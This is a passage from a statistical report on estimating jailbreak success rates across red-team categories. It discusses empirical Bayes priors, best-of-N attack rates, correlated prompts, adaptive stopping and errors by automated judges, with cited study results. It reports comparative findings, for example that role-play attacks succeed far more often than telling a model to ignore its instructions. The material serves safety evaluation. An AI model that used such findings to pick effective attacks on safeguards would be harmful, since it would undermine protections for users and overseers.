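With ten attempts per category, identification is hardly a problem for posterior means. In the running example, the estimate for a category with three successes in ten was 28% under the beta prior and 17% under the NPMLE. With unlimited categories, a gap like that would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point, so it comes from having only twenty categories.

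The prior as a whole becomes clear much more slowly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) measures the error in an estimated prior by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Priors A and B are 24 percentage points apart by this measure.

*Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) summarizes the main result for K categories with n attempts each: the NPMLE's error is at most of order 1/n, while treating the raw rates as the true ones gives an error of order 1/√n + 1/√K. The 1/n bound holds when n is at most of order log K, so it applies to thousands of categories with a few attempts each and gives little reassurance about twenty categories with ten attempts each.

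### Computing bounds for other questions

Analysts can also calculate such ranges numerically by putting the prior on a grid of candidate rates and finding the weights that minimize and maximize the quantity of interest. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the distribution of counts. For a posterior mean or probability, both the quantity and the constraints are linear in the weights, so standard linear programming can find both ends of the range.

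Reporting a range is an old idea. Chen and Lei credit Sivaganesan and Berger with bounding the posterior means of success rates in 1993 by placing conditions on the moments of an otherwise unknown prior. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) lists 1975 work by Lord and Cressie that also relies on the lower moments.

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) apply linear programming to hiring experiments. In one experiment, researchers sent each job two fictitious applications with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names. Kline and Walters count a job as discriminatory if the chance of a callback depends on the applicant's race.

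Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the jobs that called back two applicants do not discriminate. Of all jobs with two callbacks, 34% called only the white applicants. A job that ignores race would do this one time in six. By Bayes' rule, the share of non-discriminating jobs among those that called only the two white applicants is at most

(1/6) × 0.56 / 0.34 ≈ 27%.

Four applications per job are thus enough to conclude that most of these employers discriminate. They are much less informative about the employers that called nobody back, of which as few as 5% may discriminate. A category with no successful jailbreaks is similarly hard to judge.

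These bounds treat the distribution of counts as known, but the observed frequencies may not match what any prior could produce. In the running example, one category had five successes in ten attempts and none had four, yet any prior that predicts some categories with five also predicts some with four. Kline and Walters instead use the closest distribution that some prior could produce, but this still ignores sampling error.

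Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, account for sampling error in an experiment in Mexico City with four female and four male applicants per job. Kline and Walters had estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. When Gu and colleagues allowed every prior whose predictions were reasonably close to the observed frequencies, this lower bound fell to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, the bound fell only from 97% to 88%.

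Gu and colleagues also point out that a tiny change in the prior can make the probability of discrimination jump. The probability is zero if every employer's two callback rates are equal, but rises to one if they all differ by one part in ten billion. The share of categories that can never be jailbroken has the same problem, because a category with a success rate of one in ten billion counts as vulnerable.

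### Rates near zero

If a category's true success rate is 1%, ten jailbreak attempts will all fail 90% of the time, just as they would if the rate were 0%. Over 1,000 attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed at the 1% rate. Ten attempts per category are therefore weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do.

The theory of moments makes this precise. Suppose that the true prior is a beta distribution and every category has n = 2k attempts. Among all the priors that give the same distribution of counts, the largest possible share of categories at exactly 0% is

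k! · β(β + 1)…(β + k − 1) / [ (α + 1)…(α + k) · (α + β)…(α + β + k − 1) ].

For α = 1/3 and β = 4/3, the largest possible share is 60% with two attempts (prior A), 28% with ten and 6.6% with a hundred. The smallest is zero in each case.

Even with unlimited categories, the best-of-1000 rate could therefore be anywhere from 72% to nearly 100% with ten attempts (the beta prior gives 90%). This range is far wider than the 0.3-point range for posterior means because nearly all of the disagreement is about rates too low to show up in ten attempts.

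The range shrinks quickly as attempts increase. A polynomial of degree n can approximate (1 − θ)^N to within 2·exp(−n²/N) for every success rate θ between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and N = 1,000, the error is below 0.0001, so any two priors that fit the counts have best-of-1000 rates within 0.02 percentage points of each other. As a rough guide, n attempts per category can determine best-of-N rates for N well below n², given enough categories.

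Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per query to predict best-of-1000 rates with SABER, so identification limited the predictions less than having only 159 queries. Suppose 16 of those queries share a true success rate of either 0% or 0.05%. If it is 0.05%, there is still a 45% chance that all 1,600 attempts on them fail, but the best-of-1000 rate for the whole set would be four percentage points higher than if it were 0%. When the data can't distinguish such cases, the prediction depends on the assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution.

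The assumption worked fairly well where Feng and colleagues could check it, but SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve set-ups, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation. The largest error, six points, came from one of the three set-ups that failed the goodness-of-fit check. However, the set-up with the worst fit had an error of only 2.3 points, so the check does not reliably indicate the size of the error. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to an unusual number of queries with success rates near 0% or 100%.

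Goodness-of-fit tests also can't distinguish between priors with the same first n moments. The tests compare predicted and observed counts, and these priors predict the same counts for n attempts per query. A good fit to ten attempts per query is therefore weak evidence that the prior predicts a best-of-1000 rate accurately.

A plain beta prior implies that every query eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of queries never do, so the best-of-N rate levels off at 1 − π. This is more realistic for a model with hard filters, but a small number of attempts do not determine π. SABER's record supports predictions up to about 1,000 attempts on similar queries, but not a claim about whether the rate will eventually reach 100%.

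### What a clean result can show

Many evaluations end with no successes at all in the most dangerous categories. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the rate of harmful responses is p, or that it is half of p. If all n attempts fail, the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one are multiplied by

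[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The table gives the number of independent attempts needed to meet three standards.

| Harm rate p | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | For a clean result to have under a 5% chance at rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks, which have at most 2,100 prompts, are adequate for harms that occur around 1% of the time but far too small for rare ones. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. Even 100,000 attempts without a harmful response cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

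With 520 prompts, finding no harm shifts the odds more than observing a single safeguard failure does, provided that the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%. This is because finding no harm is surprising when several cases were expected.

Ten attempts are far fewer than any of these numbers. For a harm rate of 1%, ten failures multiply the odds by 0.95, so the odds barely change. Empirical Bayes can still give the category a low estimate, but that estimate rests mostly on the prior. Counts from other categories with ten attempts each can't show whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.01% either, because priors that differ greatly near zero fit those counts equally well.

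Better attacks can help more than additional prompts. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators seldom know either percentage, and Kaur recommends measuring the rate for unsafe models on a model known to be capable of the harm.

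### How many units a nonparametric estimate needs

Sampling error is easiest to isolate with normally distributed measurements, which do identify the whole prior under mild conditions. In Efron's example, each unit has a true value between −3 and 3 and one measurement with an error variance of 1. The table uses Efron's error formulas to show approximately how many units are needed to answer three questions about units with a measurement of 2.5, if each answer is to have a standard error of 10% of its value.

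| Question about the true value | Raw frequencies | Smoothed frequencies | True values observed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its average | 1,936 | 200 | 290 |
| The average of its square | 8,281 | 480 | 840 |
| The probability that it is zero or less | 187 million | 150,000 | 25,600 |

The probability is hard to estimate partly because it is small, about 3%, so even an analyst who could see the true values would need 25,600 units. The rest of the difficulty comes from the sharp cut-off at zero, which makes the inversion in f-modelling especially sensitive to noise.

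Smoothing with a six-parameter curve greatly reduces the requirements but adds some bias, which is not included in these figures. The gap between averages and threshold probabilities also applies to success rates, although the numbers do not carry over directly.

### The fitted beta prior with twenty categories

Twenty categories determine the two parameters of a beta prior poorly. For the running example, the maximum likelihood estimate of α is 0.44. If β is refitted for each α, values of α from about 0.18 to 1.1 keep the log-likelihood within 1.92 of its maximum, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. The table compares the fits at the two ends of this interval with the best fit.

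| | Low end | Best fit | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| β | 0.92 | 1.87 | 4.4 |
| Posterior mean, 0 successes in 10 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Posterior mean, 3 successes in 10 | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Posterior mean, 9 successes in 10 | 83% | 77% | 65% |
| Best-of-1000 rate | 74% | 94% | 99.7% |

The estimate for three successes hardly changes because it is close to the overall average. The estimates for the safest and most vulnerable categories change much more. The best-of-1000 rate is almost as uncertain as it was with unlimited categories and no assumption about the prior's shape, even though this table assumes a beta prior.

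More attempts per category would reduce the standard error of α only up to a point. With twenty categories, it is 0.20 at ten attempts each and would still be 0.11 if the evaluators knew every true rate exactly, because twenty rates give limited information about the shape of the distribution they come from. Adding categories has no such limit, since the standard error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Reducing it to 10% of α would take about 400 categories with ten attempts each.

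Feng and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts when the true prior has α = 0.4 and β = 4. The standard error of α was smallest with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 queries, and the standard error of β was smallest with about five attempts on each of 2,000.

This advice assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, so the common rates also determine how many very low ones there are. Without that assumption, ten attempts per query would not be enough to determine the best-of-1000 rate, however many queries the evaluators added. A team that wants to predict how often persistent attacks succeed should therefore make a hundred or more attempts on at least some of its queries, and should choose those queries without regard to their early results.

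## How red-team data break the assumptions

All the methods so far assume that categories are draws from one prior and that attempts within a category are independent trials scored by a single standard. Red-team evaluations often violate these assumptions. Adding more categories does not reduce the resulting errors, because each new category has the same problem.

### Categories that do not belong together

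A single prior makes sense when categories are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, evaluators know nothing that distinguishes one category's true rate from another's. Often they do know something, because developers protect some categories, most clearly biological weapons, far more heavily than others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in this time for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies attributes such gains to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers that flag harmful interactions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that automated attacks could break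 fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, while in other domains, such as cyber and influence operations, a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

An invented evaluation illustrates the effect of pooling fifteen ordinary categories with five heavily protected ones. The ordinary categories have true rates drawn from a beta prior with α = 3 and β = 7 (mean 30%), and the protected categories have rates drawn from one with α = 0.2 and β = 19.8 (mean 1%). Evaluators make ten attempts in each category. The pooled estimates use a single beta prior with the mean and variance of all twenty categories together.

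| Category and result | Group's own prior | Pooled prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0 of 10 | 15% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary, 3 of 10 | 30% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary, 6 of 10 | 45% | 47.9% |
| Protected, 0 of 10 | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Protected, 1 of 10 | 4.0% | 14.1% |

After ten failures, pooling makes the estimate for a protected category about ten times what it should be and halves the estimate for an ordinary category. It also shrinks the ordinary categories too little, because the pooled prior treats the gap between the groups as variation among categories. For protected categories, the typical error is 7.4 percentage points with the pooled prior, compared with 3.1 for the raw rates and 1.8 with the group's own prior. Ordinary categories still benefit from pooling, with a typical error of 10.6 points compared with 13.8 for the raw rates.

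A more flexible prior would not solve the problem. Even an analyst who knew the exact mix of true rates but ignored the labels would estimate 3.8% for every category with no successes, which is right on average across those categories but wrong for both groups.

Some divisions by type of harm matter less. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren et al., 2026) tested 363 attack scenarios on four models, in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success. The study found no credible difference between its three harm categories, which were illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The odds of success for illegal activities were 0.74 times those for disinformation, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.16. With intervals this wide, there could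 still be real differences, and all three categories are much broader than biological weapons.

Technique mattered far more. The odds of success for role-play were about seven times those for telling the model to ignore its instructions, enough to raise a 10% success rate to 44%. Language also mattered, but its effect differed by model. Pixtral Large's success rate fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the most vulnerable of the four in Spanish. Using one prior for the three harm categories seems reasonable here, but using one for all techniques would not account for the known differences between them.

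The instructions given to red-teamers can also create differences between categories. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, derived 45 sets of instructions from five real templates, then ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacker and judge. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very narrowly produced more successes than those in between. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. If specialists write detailed instructions for one category and generalists write vague ones for another, the difference in success rates partly reflects the instructions.

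The obvious repair is to estimate a separate prior for each group, but this loses much of the ideal saving when there are few categories. In the normal model described earlier, estimating one prior for twenty categories keeps 85% of that saving. With K categories in G equal groups, separate priors keep (K − 3G)/K of it, which is only 40% for four groups of five. Separate priors can still be worthwhile because the categories within each group are more alike, which makes the ideal saving larger.

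A small group of well-protected categories may not provide enough data to estimate a prior. In the invented evaluation, there is about a two-in-three chance that all fifty attempts on the five protected categories would fail. The fitted prior would then put every rate at exactly zero. It would be safer to report an upper limit for the group's average rate, which is 7.1% after fifty failures. A regression can give each group its own target while sharing one estimate of the spread, and a full Bayesian model can estimate how much the groups differ.

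### Attempts that share a prompt

Ten attempts provide less information if they reuse the same few prompts. Suppose evaluators make n attempts in a category, using each prompt or template m times. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two attempts that share a prompt. The variance of the raw rate is then

θ(1 − θ)/n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because each attempt tends to agree with m − 1 others. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision, is

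n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The effective sample size is n, the number of attempts, when ρ is 0. It falls to the number of prompts when ρ is 1, because repeated attempts at the same prompt then add no information.

Ford and colleagues' results suggest a plausible value for ρ. Their outcomes varied more with the scenario than with the choice of model, and the scenario effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale. If the average success rate is around 25%, this implies a correlation ρ of about 0.3 between two attempts with the same prompt. Ten attempts that use two prompts five times each therefore carry as much information as 10/2.2, or about 4.5, independent attempts. For a true rate of 20%, the standard error rises from 12.6 to 18.8 percentage points.

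An analyst who ignores the shared prompts will mistake this extra noise for real differences between categories. The method of moments then subtracts too little sampling noise, so the estimated prior is too wide and the category estimates shrink too little. The table shows the running example with the corrected variance at ρ = 0.3, using the same counts in every row.

| Prompts behind each category's ten attempts | Effective attempts | Standard deviation of true rates | Weight on raw rate | Estimate for 0 of 10 | Estimate for 9 of 10 |
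|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10 | 23 points | 85% | 2.8% | 79% |
| Two, used five times each | 4.5 | 20 points | 61% | 7.2% | 62% |
| One, used ten times | 2.7 | 11 points | 19% | 15% | 32% |

When each category has only one prompt, the counts contain no information about ρ, because a lucky prompt and a vulnerable category produce the same results. A beta prior could therefore fit the counts perfectly and still mostly reflect how lucky the prompts were. Evaluators can avoid this by writing a new prompt for each attempt. If they reuse prompts, they should record which attempts share one, so that an analyst can estimate ρ from categories with several prompts.

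Another option is to replace the binomial distribution with one that allows for correlation between attempts. *An expectation-maximization algorithm for estimating the parameters of the correlated binomial distribution* (2022) shows how to fit a model that Luceño proposed in 1995, in which the attempts all succeed or all fail together with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. Eight of the twenty categories in the running example had no successes. If all twenty had a true rate of 18.5%, this model with ρ = 0.3 would leave an average of 6.7 with no successes, compared with two or three if the attempts were independent.

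Evaluators may also use the same template in every category, which correlates the noise between categories. A model that happens to resist the template will look safe in all of them. Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, warn that such correlations can "grossly distort" empirical Bayes estimates, and they develop methods that allow for unknown correlations in normal measurements. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) defines an effective number of units for estimating the prior. It equals the actual number when the noise is independent and drops to one when the noise is perfectly correlated, which makes the prior impossible to estimate. Twenty categories attacked with one template may therefore provide much less evidence about the prior than twenty categories with independent noise.

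Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, offer a repair for evaluations in which nobody recorded which prompts belong together. Their program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. All prompts in a cluster k share one success rate:

x_i ~ Bin(m, p_k), p_k ~ Beta(1, 1),

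where m is now the number of times the model processes each prompt. The number of clusters is unknown, so the program tries many values and gives more weight to those that make the observed results more probable. The overall success rate is the plain average of the cluster rates, so twenty near-copies of a prompt count no more than one distinctive prompt.

The researchers first checked 15 benchmarks and benchmark subsets for clustering, using a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and near 1 for tight clusters. All 15 scored above 0.6. They then tested the model on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, processed every set 25 times.

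Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Clustering the prompts reduced the mean absolute error on held-out prompts by between 4% and 73%. The largest improvement was for Mamba on prompts that ask for terminal control codes, where the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Using clusters that the researchers labelled by hand gave an estimate of 20%.

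The interval for that rate narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, which is surprising because the correction reduces the effective sample size. It narrowed because the model averages the rates of the clusters in the benchmark and does not allow for the different clusters that another team might have written. Its intervals are therefore too narrow for the true success rate as defined here, which covers new prompts produced in the same way. The model also gives every cluster a fixed uniform prior, so Llewellyn and colleagues correct for shared prompts but do not estimate a prior from the data.

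### Attempt counts that carry information

Many red teams stop working on a category once an attack succeeds, so the number of attempts is not fixed in advance. Suppose evaluators make up to ten attempts in each category and stop at the first success, and that half of the categories have a true success rate of 50% and half 0%. The average true rate is 25%, but the raw rates average 35%, because a category gets a raw rate of 100% if the first attempt succeeds, 50% if the second does, and so on. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only 8%, because the 0% categories account for most of the attempts.

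The likelihood remains valid even when evaluators decide whether to stop based on the results so far. A particular sequence with x successes and n − x failures has probability θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x), and the stopping rule adds no factor that depends on θ. Evaluators can therefore still fit a beta prior or the NPMLE by maximum likelihood and apply Bayes' rule to each category. The method of moments and Robbins's formula fail because both assume a fixed number of attempts. This likelihood is valid only if evaluators recorded every failed attempt and the success rate did not rise as attackers learned from their failures.

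The same reasoning applies to automated attackers that use recorded results to choose their next target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an attacker that gradually concentrates on the areas where it succeeds. In *RedTWIZ* (2025), four planning methods divided their attempts among several types of attack on the same model. One type received between 7 and 36 attempts, depending on the planner, and its raw success rate was 57% with the fewest attempts and 83% with the most. The 57% is four successes in seven attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 90%, so chance could explain the gap. Adaptive planning can also bias the raw rates, because an attack type that fails a few times early by chance may get no further attempts to correct its low rate.

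A different problem arises when evaluators assign attempts using knowledge that is not in the recorded results, such as a pilot test or an expert's hunch. The number of attempts then predicts the true rate. Suppose a red team makes 50 attempts in each category that it believes to be weak and five in each of the others, with equal numbers of each kind. If the average true rates are 40% and 5%, the average across categories is 22.5%, but the overall success rate is

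(50 × 40% + 5 × 5%) / 55 ≈ 37%.

Shrinking toward the overall rate of 37% raises the estimates for the well-defended categories, which move the most because they have only five attempts each. Fitting one prior by maximum likelihood also overestimates their success rates, because it assumes that large and small categories have the same distribution of true rates.

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) presents a method that corrects for this kind of dependence. Its main application is economic mobility in US neighbourhoods, such as the chance that a Black child from a poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Neighbourhoods with few such families have noisier estimates but tend to offer better chances, so ordinary shrinkage pulls their estimates toward an average that is too low for them. For a few measures, choosing neighbourhoods by the shrunken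 estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones.

Chen's method, CLOSE, lets the centre and width of the prior depend on the standard error σ_i of each estimate Y_i:

θ_i = m(σ_i) + s(σ_i) · τ_i, τ_i ~ G₀.

Here G₀ is a distribution of any shape with mean 0 and variance 1, and it is the same for all units. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate m(σ) by regressing the estimates on their standard errors, and s²(σ) as the variance of the estimates around that curve minus σ².
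2. Convert each estimate to (Y_i − m(σ_i)) / s(σ_i), divide its standard error by s(σ_i), and compute the NPMLE of G₀ from the converted data.
3. Calculate posterior means on the converted scale and convert them back.

CLOSE moves each noisy estimate toward the average for units whose estimates are equally noisy. In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in mean squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures.

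CLOSE does not carry over directly to small red-team categories, because it assumes normally distributed estimates with known standard errors. The standard error of a success rate depends on the rate, so it would predict θ_i even if evaluators assigned attempts at random. It is also zero when every attempt fails. A binomial version could let the mean of a beta prior rise or fall with n_i, but twenty categories would hardly support more than a straight-line trend. This version would suit evaluators who used outside knowledge to decide how many attempts to make in each category, but it would be wrong for a team that stops at the first success, because n_i then depends on the outcomes of the attempts.

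Chen and Lei treat both the number of attempts and the true success rate in each category as fixed, so their estimate of the total error does not require the two to be unrelated. However, their method still pulls every category toward one overall rate. The simplest solution is to make the same number of attempts in every category, fit the prior to those attempts, and analyse any extra attempts on suspected weak spots separately.

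### Judges that make mistakes

The true success rate θ_i describes what a particular judge would report in the long run. Evaluators usually care about r_i, the share of attempts that succeed by the criterion they had in mind. Let Se be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real successes that it accepts, and Fp its *false-positive rate*, the share of real failures that it accepts by mistake. Adding the two kinds of accepted attempt gives

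θ_i = Se · r_i + Fp · (1 − r_i).

Even if no attempt succeeds, the measured success rate will on average equal the judge's false-positive rate, Fp. If Fp is 5%, a category with no real successes has a 40% chance of at least one apparent success in ten attempts, and a chance of over 99% in a hundred. False positives inflate best-of-N rates the most, because a single one is enough to mark a request as broken.

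If the judge has the same error rates in every category, its errors shift the prior's centre and multiply the prior's width by Se − Fp, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Empirical Bayes then estimates the distribution of reported rates accurately, but adding categories does not bring that distribution closer to the distribution of true success rates.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide enough data in *What Counts as Attack Success?* to calculate these error rates. They applied eight judges to the same responses from two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One researcher labelled 1,040 of the responses using a written guideline and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table covers four of the judges.

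| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 78% |

OpenAI Moderation's reported rate is closer to 4.6% than Llama Guard's, although most of its reported successes are false. Its false positives happen to make up for the real successes it misses. Even a small false-positive rate matters because failures outnumber successes by about twenty to one.

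The errors also depended on the type of harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama-3, and 14 of the 16 were responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation, which has no category for misinformation, wrongly flagged many refusals of requests about bombs and weapons. A table of success rates by category based on either judge would make misinformation look safer than it is, and one based on OpenAI Moderation would also make weapons look more dangerous. An analyst would treat these differences as real variation between categories and shrink the estimates too little.

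Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured such differences across 25 attack categories in Garak. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored each one with both Garak's default judge (usually a set of fixed rules) and a language model. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. They used a second language model as the reference for those 22 categories. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

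The default judge agreed with that reference 72% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 2% to 100% by category. The language-model judge reached 89%, though the default judge was more accurate in four categories. Neither judge reached 60% in a category about controversial topics, so the criterion for success there may be unclear. Erez and colleagues report that success rates can shift by up to 33 percentage points depending on the judge. Their intervals extend above and below the reported rate by the judge's full error rate, which is a worst case because misses and false positives partly cancel.

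Measured success rates for two categories may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, where the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false positives on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen with two categories of one model.

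If Se and Fp are known, an analyst can solve the equation for the real rate:

r_i = (θ_i − Fp) / (Se − Fp).

Because this formula is linear, it also converts posterior means, if the prior is limited to reported rates between Fp and Se. An ordinary beta prior also covers rates outside that range. In the running example, the beta prior gives an estimate of 2.8% for a category with no successes, which the formula would turn into −2.6% with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Restricting the NPMLE's grid to the range between Fp and Se, or fitting the prior to r_i directly, prevents such results.

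Estimating the judge's error rates requires labelled responses, ideally from every category. When attacks rarely succeed, most of these responses come from failed attacks, so the false positive rate can be estimated much more precisely than sensitivity. For example, a set of 1,040 labelled responses included only 48 successful attacks. Llama Guard correctly identified 45 of them, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 83% to 99%.

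### Different meanings of success

Two published rates can also differ because evaluators count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison between one attack method with a success rate of 89% and another with 31%. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second was judged on a single response. In their own test on a small Llama 2 model, they sent 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge.

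The same problem arises within a table if testers make more attempts per request in some categories than in others. With a 5% chance per attempt, the success rate is 5% for one attempt, 40% for the best of ten and 92% for the best of 50. Fitting one prior to all three rates would mean treating these differences in scoring as differences in vulnerability.

Best-of-k rates are comparable across categories when every request gets the same number of attempts, but they can still rank the categories differently from single-attempt rates. Suppose every request in category A has a 5% chance of success per attempt, while in category B a fifth of the requests have a 50% chance and the rest never succeed. With one attempt per request, B has the higher success rate, at 10% against 5%, but with ten attempts A does, at about 40% against 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they made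 a model's responses more random. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives both the share of scenarios that were breakable and the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Even in the domains where most scenarios were breakable, individual attempts rarely succeeded. If an evaluator mixed the two rates in one table, the same category could look either safe or badly exposed, depending on which rate was used.

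Categories may also differ in what they ask the model to do. In the set of 160 prompts described earlier, some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% without any jailbreak. Many of their prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Human judges may also apply different standards to different categories. In Wan and colleagues' guideline, giving steps for making a weapon counts as a success even if they would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. Extreme rates caused by such differences widen the fitted prior and weaken shrinkage for every other category.

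Evaluators who kept every verdict can recalculate all categories with the same k. For a request with x successes in n planned attempts, an unbiased estimate of the best-of-k rate is

1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. Two successes in ten attempts give a best-of-five rate of 78%. If only the best-of-k results survive, the analyst has to assume that every request in a category is equally vulnerable. In category B, that assumption would turn a best-of-ten rate of 20% into a single-attempt rate of 2.2%, when the true figure is 10%.

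## Whether shrunken estimates beat raw rates

The expected saving of 15% for the running example assumes that the true rates come from a known beta prior. An evaluator with real counts has to estimate the prior, and wants to know whether it makes the estimates for those same categories more accurate. Stated exactly, the question is whether the fitted prior lowers

(1/K) Σ_i (θ̂_i − θ_i)²,

where θ̂_i is the estimate for category i. Theory cannot settle this in advance because, as explained earlier, Stein's guarantee does not cover success rates. Analysts therefore need ways to check it from data.

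### Using the same counts twice

Empirical Bayes uses each category's count twice, once to fit the prior and once to calculate the posterior mean. This is not circular in itself, because each category supplies only a small part of the evidence about the prior, so what the prior adds to that category's estimate comes mostly from the other categories.

An analyst can measure the effect of the double use by refitting the prior without the category in question. In the running example, leaving out a category with no successes raises its estimate from 2.8% to 3.1% under the method of moments. Leaving out the category with nine successes changes its estimate more, from 79% to 70%. That category provides much of the evidence that high success rates exist, so including it in the fit reduces the shrinkage of its own estimate.

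Using the same counts to estimate both the prior and the category rates does more harm when there are few categories or the prior is very flexible. Those counts also can't fairly test the shrunken estimates against the raw rates, because the raw rates match them perfectly and would always score better. A fair test needs results that were not used to compute the estimates.

### Data thinning

The question concerns the true rates of all the categories in the table, so holding out whole categories would not help. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to split each observation instead. For a binomial count, *data thinning* means randomly dividing a category's n attempts into a part for fitting and a part for testing.

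If evaluators kept only the totals, they can draw the split from the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that a fitting part of k attempts contains a of the x successes is

C(x, a) · C(n − x, k − a) / C(n, k).

If ten attempts with three successes are split evenly at random, the fitting half contains zero, one, two or three successes with probabilities of 8%, 42%, 42% and 8%. The success counts in the two halves are both binomial with the same true rate as the full set. They are independent because attempts are assigned without regard to their verdicts, so luck in the fitting half does not predict luck in the testing half.

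The score is the average squared difference between the estimates from the fitting part and the raw rates in the testing part. With m test attempts in a category, its expected value is

(expected squared error of θ̂_i) + θ_i(1 − θ_i)/m.

The second term is noise in the test results. It is the same for every method, so it cancels when an analyst compares two methods on the same split.

Neufeld and colleagues show that when attempts are split into one part for fitting and another for testing, each part carries information about the true rate in proportion to its size. A larger fitting part gives better estimates but a noisier test. The method cannot split a single attempt, and an even split of ten attempts tests estimates based on only five.

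Thinning also relies on independent attempts. If attempts that share a prompt end up in both parts, the same luck affects the estimates and the test. This favours the raw rates, which follow that luck most closely. Evaluators who reuse prompts should keep all attempts at a given prompt in the same part.

### One split of the running example

The table shows one possible even split of the twenty categories. Applying the method of moments to the fitting half gives a prior mean of 19% and a weight of 66% on the raw rate. The last two columns give each category's squared error in squared percentage points.

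| Successes in fitting half | Successes in testing half | Categories | Shrunken estimate | Error of raw rate | Error of shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 6.5% | 0 | 42 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6.5% | 400 | 183 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 19.7% | 400 | 386 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 19.7% | 0 | 0 |
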